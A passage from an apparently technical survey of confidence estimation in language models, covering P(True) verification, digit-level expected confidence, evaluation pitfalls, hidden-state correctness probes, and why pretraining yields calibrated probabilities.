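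For Llama-3.2-3B, the score is lower on harder problems. The average score can't differ from the accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 0.72 on GSM8K and at most 0.51 on GSMHard. The same model's whole-response average stayed at about 0.9 on both. But the second run doesn't always improve the results. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the arithmetic mean over the whole response, which needs no second run, had a lower ECE than standard P(True) (0.053 compared with 0.097) and a better Brier score (0.131 compared with 0.143).

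Results on the science questions of ARC-Challenge were similarly mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asking Microsoft's Phi-2 to verify its answer gave an ECE of 0.064 or 0.080, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.134 for a score based on the answer's average log-likelihood. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, verification lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.320 or 0.339, but the Brier score was still at least 0.360, much worse than the 0.250 that results from giving every answer a score of 0.5.

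P(True) can also fail to rank answers. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 on questions about tables, across three models. For Google's Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.812. The follow-up question can therefore be uninformative even when another signal from the same model works well. The paper's conclusion that this second pass "actively destroys" the model's original signal goes too far, because the stated confidence is still available.

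*Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in conversations, P(True) was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones before and after a follow-up message. The score barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer. It changed mainly when the user countered with a different answer.

### Asking in place

Standard P(True) makes the model read the question and its full reply again, which is slow when the reply contains pages of reasoning. The in-place version that Ma and colleagues tested adds the True/False question to the end of the original reply. If the system has saved the model's internal state from writing that reply, it only has to process the added question. This cut the tokens processed for verification by an average of 88%.

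Ma and colleagues describe the two versions as comparably calibrated. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, including the easier SVAMP problems, the in-place version had an equal or lower ECE in 10 and a higher one in 5. Its average ECE was 0.198, against 0.185 for the standard version. But four of the five increases were for Llama models, and the ones on GSMHard were large. Llama-3.2-3B's ECE nearly doubled, from 0.251 to 0.481. The in-place version is therefore a reasonable replacement for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, where the standard version improved little on the answer tokens. It is riskier for the Llama models, where the standard version helped most.

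### From True or False to a percentage

The follow-up question can also ask for a number. Models tend to write the same few numbers again and again, but the probabilities of the digits contain more detail. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked models for a label and a percentage in one reply. They then replaced the written percentage with its expected value over the possible digits:

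$$c = \frac{1}{100}\left(\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)\right)$$

Suppose a model writes "95" as its percentage confidence, with these invented probabilities. For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. Weighting the digits by their probabilities gives 87 for the tens and 4 for the units, so the confidence is 0.91 instead of 0.95.

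This is an approximation, because the second digit's probabilities apply only after the 9 that the model wrote. Getting the probabilities after an 8 would require another run. The error is small, in this case at most 0.3 × 9, or 2.7 percentage points. The formula also assumes that each digit is a separate token, and a written "100" needs separate handling because its first two digits would count as 10. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) avoids the approximation by asking for a single digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a ten-point range.

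Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets: two of movie-review sentiment, one of question topics and one of product searches. The averages were:

| Score | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Written percentage | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Expected value over digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
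| Average of four written percentages | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy as the system rejects more of its least confident answers. Higher is better. The expected value did about as well on this measure as averaging four replies, with a quarter of the compute. It hardly changed the ECE, so the scores still need correcting.

The main benefit of expected values is a finer choice of thresholds. The written percentages took only 8 to 12 different values on each dataset, while the expected values took between 630 and 2,227. On one sentiment dataset, more than half of the written percentages were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next threshold meant rejecting 39.7%. With expected values, the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1%.

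Having so few distinct confidence values also distorts the evaluation. Many researchers compute AUARC by drawing straight lines between the available thresholds, as if the system could operate at any point along them. Suppose a classifier is right 65% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once the system rejects everything, so the line runs from 0.65 to 1 and the area under it is 0.825. That area is higher than any method in the study achieved, even though the constant confidence is useless for choosing which answers to reject. A stepwise curve, which holds accuracy constant until the next real threshold, gives 0.65.

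This choice reversed the study's ranking of methods. Agreement among four sampled labels came first with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). The label-token probability, which takes many different values, scored 0.723 either way. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepwise version for every method.

When the entropy of the confidence tokens is close to zero, the model puts almost all its probability on one number, so the expected value is almost the same as the written number and adds little detail. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't improve, and the entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low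 throughout.

### Bias toward the model's own answers

All these methods have the model judge its own answers, which is a problem partly because models tend to rate any answer they see as true. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* addresses this by also computing P(True) for alternative answers and normalizing across them. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.90, comparing the two shows that it only slightly favors Canberra, which the 0.95 alone would not show. However, the normalized score depends on which alternatives are included, and a wrong answer can score well if the others are worse.

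Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open chat models the same MMLU answers twice, once in the model's turn and once as part of the user's message. They asked about all four options of each question, so most of the answers were wrong and many weren't what the model would have chosen. The table gives the ECE of P(True) over all the options, with the base version of each model for comparison.

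| Model | Base model | Answer in model's turn | Answer in user's turn | Extra confidence in model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.161 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.403 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
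| Average | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.158 |

Every model was more confident in answers from its own turn. The average increase was even larger, at 0.268, when the models chose a verbal label such as "high". Outside multiple choice, P(True) was also higher, by an average of 0.195 for GSM8K, 0.094 for TruthfulQA and 0.075 for MMLU questions without options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice MMLU, P(True) was 0.076 higher and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.077 higher.

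Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would predict the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model gives higher confidence to an answer in its own turn because it would otherwise have written a different one, but they didn't test this explanation directly. In the versions that asked for stated confidence, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may account for some of the effect there.

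Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking about it. On MMLU, this closed about half of the average gap in ECE between the chat models and their base versions, without retraining. The reduction in ECE ranged from 0.002 for Qwen3 4B to 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE was still 0.403 afterward. They don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the models also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just gave lower scores.

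The standard P(True) prompt that Ma and colleagues used already puts the answer in the user's message, while their in-place version leaves it in the model's turn. The in-place version's savings may therefore come with more overconfidence. The large increases in ECE for the Llama models on GSMHard fit this explanation, but the DeepSeek results don't, since that model's ECE was lower with the in-place version on every dataset. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they included a worked example.

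## Training a correctness head on hidden states

A correctness head turns one of the model's hidden states directly into a confidence score, so it avoids the second question that P(True) requires. It needs training on graded answers first, and it can't work on models whose providers withhold the hidden states.

### Building a head

Training starts with a set of questions and the model's own answers to them. Servedio et al. (2025) point out that many earlier studies of truth in hidden states used synthetic statements, which limits how far their results apply to text the model writes itself. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 TriviaQA questions and the answers of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

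Each answer then needs a correctness label, and the head learns whatever the labels measure, including their errors. Xi and colleagues used another model to grade the answers and checked 700 of its decisions by hand. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that the token limit can also distort the labels on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. A head trained with the lower limit would partly learn to predict which answers get cut off.

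The next choice is which layer's hidden state the head should read, since a model with 40 layers has at least 40 hidden states for every token. In Xi and colleagues' tests, heads performed best when they read from about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, and their performance on new datasets got worse toward the last layers.

The best token to read depends on what the head should predict. Xi and colleagues read the last token before the answer, when the model has finished reasoning. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, a later version of their paper on exact answer tokens, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read those tokens and detected errors better than existing methods. Waiting until the model has answered can help a lot. *HARISSA* (2026), which studies such checks for models that run on local devices, compared heads before and after the answer. AUROC rose from 0.63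 before the answer to 0.83 after it on the medical exam questions of MedQA, and from 0.81 to 0.92 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The simplest head is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose the one after "Canberra" has only three, 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and that the weights are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 with b = 0.4 (all invented). The weighted sum plus b is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a confidence of 0.82.

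Training picks the w and b that minimize the cross-entropy loss over N graded answers, where y_i is the correctness label of answer i and p_i is its score:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

A score of 0.82 adds about 0.2 to the cross-entropy loss if the answer is right and about 1.7 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

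This loss helps explain why heads tend to be well calibrated on questions like those they were trained on. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the scores on the training set add up to the number of right answers, and the average score equals the model's accuracy. Nothing guarantees this on a new dataset where the model is right less often.

The test set must contain new questions, not just new answers to questions the head was trained on. If five answers to the Canberra question are in the training set and a sixth is in the test set, the head can do well by recognizing the question. Kirin reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the best layer's result on the same data used to pick that layer, which also tends to make a head look better than it is.

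If the model's weights stay frozen, researchers call the head a probe. A probe can only use information that the hidden state already contains in a form a small classifier can extract. If training also changes the model, the model can learn to compute new signals for the head. This may improve the head's scores, but those scores are weaker evidence about what the original model represented.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

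In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a head together with the whole model to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. The head reads the last token of the question. They also tried training the model to write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the head.

The labels came from sampling 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. Suppose the question was the capital of Australia and the model answered Canberra in 24 of the 30 samples. The training set would then contain the question 24 times with the label "I know" and 6 times with "I don't know". The score that minimizes the cross-entropy over these copies is 24/30, or 0.80, so the yes-or-no labels together act as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1.

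A large share of correct samples doesn't always mean that the model knows something. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to the researcher Owain Evans.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes two correctness heads for a 52-billion-parameter model. One was trained on TriviaQA alone, and the other on TriviaQA, Lambada, arithmetic problems and Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8K problems.

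| Test | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The head trained on trivia was very well calibrated on TriviaQA but often poorly calibrated on the other tasks. It ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the head whose training included arithmetic. On Lambada it gave uniformly low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 0.5 would get.

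The head trained on trivia was underconfident on most new tasks. More varied training data reduced the calibration error on GSM8K, but the scores went from too low to too high. Anyone using a head on a new kind of question therefore can't assume they know whether its scores will be too high or too low.

P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the head was trained only on questions without it. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the head gave 18%. When the prompt also included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, it gave 78%. Partial solutions to GSM8K problems also raised the score, and hints that led to the right answer raised it more than misleading ones did.

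### Intermediate answers of reasoning models

A reasoning model often reaches several answers before it settles on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained heads to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split the reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signaled a new attempt, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the answer in each piece. The head's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. They also tried heads with a small extra layer, but a linear head often did as well.

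Most intermediate answers were right, so Zhang and colleagues gave right and wrong answers different weights in the loss. This can distort the probabilities. If right answers count k times as much as wrong ones, the score that minimizes the expected loss for an answer with a true chance q of being right is kq/(kq + 1 − q). With k = 0.25, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would get a score of 0.5. They also tuned the weighting, and most of the scores were still well calibrated. The table gives ECE and Brier score for heads tested on the dataset they were trained on. MATH and AIME contain competition math problems, and KnowLogic contains logic questions. The Llama and Qwen models are versions trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated.

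| Dataset | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.05 / 0.17 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.13 |
| MATH | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| AIME | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| KnowLogic | 0.07 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.15 |

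Zhang and colleagues describe the ECE as below 0.1, which is true of 18 of the 24 results. Four of the six exceptions are on AIME. On KnowLogic, discrimination is weak despite a low ECE. The head for Llama-8B has an ECE of 0.07 there, but its Brier score of 0.23 is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5.

For the same model, they also tested each head on the other datasets. These are the AUROC and the ECE:

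| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test's own dataset | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | |

As with P(IK), heads often still ranked answers well on a new dataset even when their probabilities were poorly calibrated there. The head trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME, but its ECE was three times as high. Both ranking and calibration transferred between GSM8K and MATH.

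The hidden states contain some information about whether an answer will be correct well before the model gives it. On MATH, the head's classifications were right about 65% of the time a tenth of the way into a piece of reasoning and 79% of the time at best. Most of that gain came just before the answer. The same method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model that was not trained in long reasoning.

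### Probe scores and stated confidence

Xi and colleagues compared a logistic probe with the confidence that a reasoning model writes next to its answer. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten replies per question. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
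| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also had better AUROC and Brier scores than stated confidence on every dataset for both models. On EntityQuestions with Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. The probe was less useful on SimpleQA-Verified, where its AUROC with Ministral-3-8B was 0.628, compared with 0.531 for stated confidence.

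The probe is unsurprisingly better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, since it was trained on 10,000 graded questions and the stated confidence used none. A fairer comparison uses the same graded questions to remap the stated confidence. When Xi and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B, the ECE of its stated confidence on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the other three datasets, the remapped confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

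The probe's advantage is therefore that its scores fell when the questions got harder. Its ECE implies that its average score on EntityQuestions was at most 0.28, whereas the model had answered about 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. In Ma and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the average token probability of a response hardly changed between datasets of very different difficulty. But the probe's success across datasets may depend on their similarity, because all four contain short factual questions. On the math problems in MATH-500, the probe still tended to score correct answers above incorrect ones, but its scores no longer matched the model's accuracy.

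### Choosing among answers to the same question

Most AUROC figures for heads combine answers to many questions, so a head can score well by recognizing easy questions. Suppose a head gives 0.9 to every answer to the Canberra question and 0.2 to every answer to an obscure question. If the model is right nine times out of ten on the first and twice out of ten on the second, the AUROC will be high, but the scores can't help choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" because both get 0.9.

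A within-question test compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, which was 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROC, depending on the dataset. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. Often at least one sampled answer was right, but the one with the highest score was wrong.

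Miglani and colleagues ran a similar test on programs. A probe on Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, scored a passing program above a failing one for the same problem 67.7% of the time. The log-probability that the model gave its own program, which requires no additional training, was higher for the passing program 70.3% of the time.

A head on a short factual question is thus better suited to deciding whether to answer than to deciding which answer to give.

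### Length and difficulty

Even a head that works across questions may be using simpler cues than the model's knowledge, such as a solution's length or topic. Long solutions are wrong more often than short ones, and some topics are harder than others. The hidden state contains information about both length and topic because it has to represent the text.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a correctness head can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. This can happen when a benchmark mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training data ends, because the questions the model gets right are almost exactly the old ones. The paper adds obscure questions about older events to break this link. It also compares every probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such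 as its year, subject, length and keywords, and counts only the improvement over that classifier as evidence of information inside the model. According to the paper, most studies of probes omit this control.

A question-only control matters more on some tasks than on others. *HARISSA* trained a separate text classifier on the questions alone. On BBH, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.74, not far below the 0.81 of the head that read the model's state before the answer. On MedQA, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing, while the head had 0.63.

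Kirin tested these explanations in sequence on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The task was to say whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in replies that hadn't yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens. But the length of the proof and the length of the prompt together gave an AUROC of 0.686.

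Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. On these, a baseline that combined log-probabilities with six facts about the question had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining the hidden states with the baseline's inputs gave 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero. One of the six facts was the correct option, which no one would know in practice, so this baseline is harder to beat than a usable one.

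Question difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the probe could also tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Kirin looked into why and found that wrong answers usually came sooner. Over all 237 such pairs, the probe ranked 76% correctly when the wrong answer came sooner and 52% otherwise. A word-frequency classifier that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so most of this signal was visible in the text. On GSM8K, the probe ranked only 53% of such pairs correctly, with an interval that includes chance.

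Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the full written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. On hard math problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while the text classifier had 0.78 and 0.77. The differences were statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum. Hidden states do seem to contain some extra information here, but a head that needs graded data and access to the network should be compared with a classifier that needs only the text.

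Xi and colleagues found a larger advantage for the probe on new datasets. They compared it with a classifier trained on the reply's length, the stated confidence, the number of hesitations and the token probability. For Qwen3-14B, the classifier's ECE was 0.042 on TriviaQA and an average of 0.332 on the other three datasets, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The relationship between these surface features and correctness changed more from one dataset to the next than that of the hidden states.

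### Errors that a calibrated head misses

A good overall ECE can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the reasoning from many points in each failed solution, usually 8 or 16 times, to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. They could then separate failed solutions into those where the model couldn't solve the problem even from the start, those that one step had made unrecoverable, and those that stayed recoverable to the end.

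For the 8B model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had ruined, but to only 47% of those that stayed recoverable. For problems that were hopeless from the start, the rate was within two percentage points of 81%. The scores could still be calibrated overall because wrong solutions were a minority of the data.

The gap between ruined and recoverable solutions was 12.5 points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 4B model after controls for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success. A differently trained probe on the same hidden states gave the ruined solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones. The blind spot therefore came at least partly from how Subhnil and colleagues trained the first probe, not just from missing information. They recommend no single fix. The probes differed in several ways, so the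 comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

### Does the head need the model's own states?

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether a head detects more than question difficulty. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, and compared the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each head had learned something specific to its model, but the differences were only about 6 percentage points.

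In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave the probes hidden states computed from the question alone. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's states usually did as well as those trained on the model's own.

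That result is less decisive than it looks, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. A probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will therefore usually be right about Llama too. Ashuach and colleagues tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they gave no advantage in math.

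The advantage on facts grew through the layers, which is consistent with the network retrieving a fact that this particular model has or hasn't stored. But the advantage was small, and all the probes did much worse on these disputed questions than on the full sets. For most questions in a typical test, the head's success depends on information that any similar model would provide.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

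Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what ten open models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. Before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option. Yax and colleagues trained a linear head together with LoRA adapters, small added matrices that change how the model processes text without altering its original weights.

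The test topics were new to the models. The confidence the models stated in words before training had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), while the head's score after training had a correlation of 0.73. Both the training and the way of measuring confidence changed, so part of the improvement could come from using a head instead of words.

They then compared the score with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the answer probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

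$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. In an invented example, a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and each of three other cities 0.01, including Canberra, the correct answer. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy on the question is 0.01. A head that tracks accuracy should give a score near 0.01, and one that tracks consistency will give one near 0.88.

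On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained score correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The score was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the training and test questions. The arithmetic test fell between the easier and harder problems in the training set, whereas the ophthalmology test had little in common with training questions from other medical fields. They measured this distance for each of 38,581 test questions and found that the score was closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on those that didn't. Heads trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when applied to science or medicine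 questions.

This could explain much of the uneven generalization in other studies. Near the training data, a head can learn which topics the model gets wrong, but elsewhere it has to rely on signs of indecision, which are useful as long as the model's firm answers are usually right. However, the correlation with distance from the training data was moderate (0.49), so distance accounts for only part of the variation. The models tested also had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning.

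Xi and colleagues' frozen probes had the same weakness with reasoning models. The researchers asked each MMLU question with the answer options in four different orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average score was 0.67. If a model consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its hidden states may resemble those it has when it is right.

### Comparison with token confidence

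Hidden states can contain information about correctness that the entropy of the first token misses. A head trained on them can therefore do more than measure how certain the model is, which token probabilities might already show. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared how well a probe and this entropy separated questions where at least one of six answers was right from questions where none was. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 for a LLaMA model and 0.11 for a Gemma model. For Qwen the two were nearly equal (0.877 and 0.879), but combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07, so the hidden states added information there too.

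Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the activations just after an answer to find out where stated confidence comes from. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Information about its confidence appeared at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they replaced the activations at that line break with ones from a low-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence in an answer it had been sure of. Replacing the activations one token later did not have this effect.

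A linear probe on the activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10%. The activations therefore contain an assessment of the answer that reflects much more than its token probabilities.

This is evidence about what the model will say, not directly about whether it is right. Correctness was also readable at the line break. However, the answer's average log-probability still predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, so the extra information behind a stated confidence doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

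### Acting on the score

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) found likely errors easier to detect than to fix. In *What Am I Missing?*, they had Qwen3 models pause while solving math problems and ask a question about their partial solution. A head predicted, from the hidden states before and after the question, how often the model would reach the right answer. Its Brier score improved from 0.157 for the 1.7B model to 0.121 for the 14B model. When the predicted success rate was low, a second copy of the model answered the question and the first rewrote its last step. These interventions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to correct a wrong one.

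Changing the activations directly didn't work either. Miglani and colleagues tried this on DiffuCoder-7B, which writes programs by repeatedly revising a draft. When they shifted its activations in the direction their probe associated with correct code, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 43.3% to 38.8%.

Scores are more useful for deciding when to stop or abstain. Zhang and colleagues ended a model's reasoning once the head's score for an intermediate answer was high enough, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Kirin withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, which raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. But when several answers to the same question were available, adding the score from a head that used only the early reasoning gave no measurable improvement over counting how many answers agreed.

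Xi and colleagues trained a model to state their probe's score in its replies, so that no one has to read its hidden states to get the score. They took Qwen3-14B's replies, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the model on the edited replies. On the three datasets other than TriviaQA, the average ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A version trained instead on the share of correct answers among repeated samples, the kind of label P(IK) uses, had an ECE of 0.227. That share was a more accurate estimate of how often the model got each training question right, but the probe's score may be easier for the model to learn because it depends only on the model's hidden state.

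## Why base models are calibrated and what post-training changes

A correctness head has to learn from graded answers. Base models are not trained on graded answers, yet the probabilities they assign to answers are often well calibrated. The chat models built from them are mostly overconfident. Much of this difference comes from what each stage of training rewards.

### Why text prediction favors accurate probabilities

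Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has to complete many sentences that name a country's capital. For each country it has narrowed the answer to two cities, and its only clue is their size. The larger city is the capital in 60% of these countries, though not in Australia (all numbers invented). If the model always gives the larger city a probability of q, its average loss is

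$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

| q | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

The loss is lowest at 0.60, which is also the calibrated value. A model that gives the larger city 0.70 has a loss 0.023 higher than necessary, and lowering all these probabilities to 0.60 would remove the excess. More generally, when a model's confidence differs systematically from its accuracy, correcting the difference would lower the loss.

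As with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, this only makes the probabilities match the text, including its mistakes.

### From tokens to meanings

The two-city example treats each answer as one token, but "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why a model trained only to predict tokens can still be calibrated over meanings. They group sampled replies by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and grade only the largest group's answer. Semantic confidence is that group's share of the replies. The theory therefore concerns agreement among samples, not the token probabilities of a single reply. The two coincide when the whole answer is one token, such as an option letter.

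Suppose that on questions where the largest group has 70% of the probability, its answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every reply in that group less likely:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in g^*]}$$

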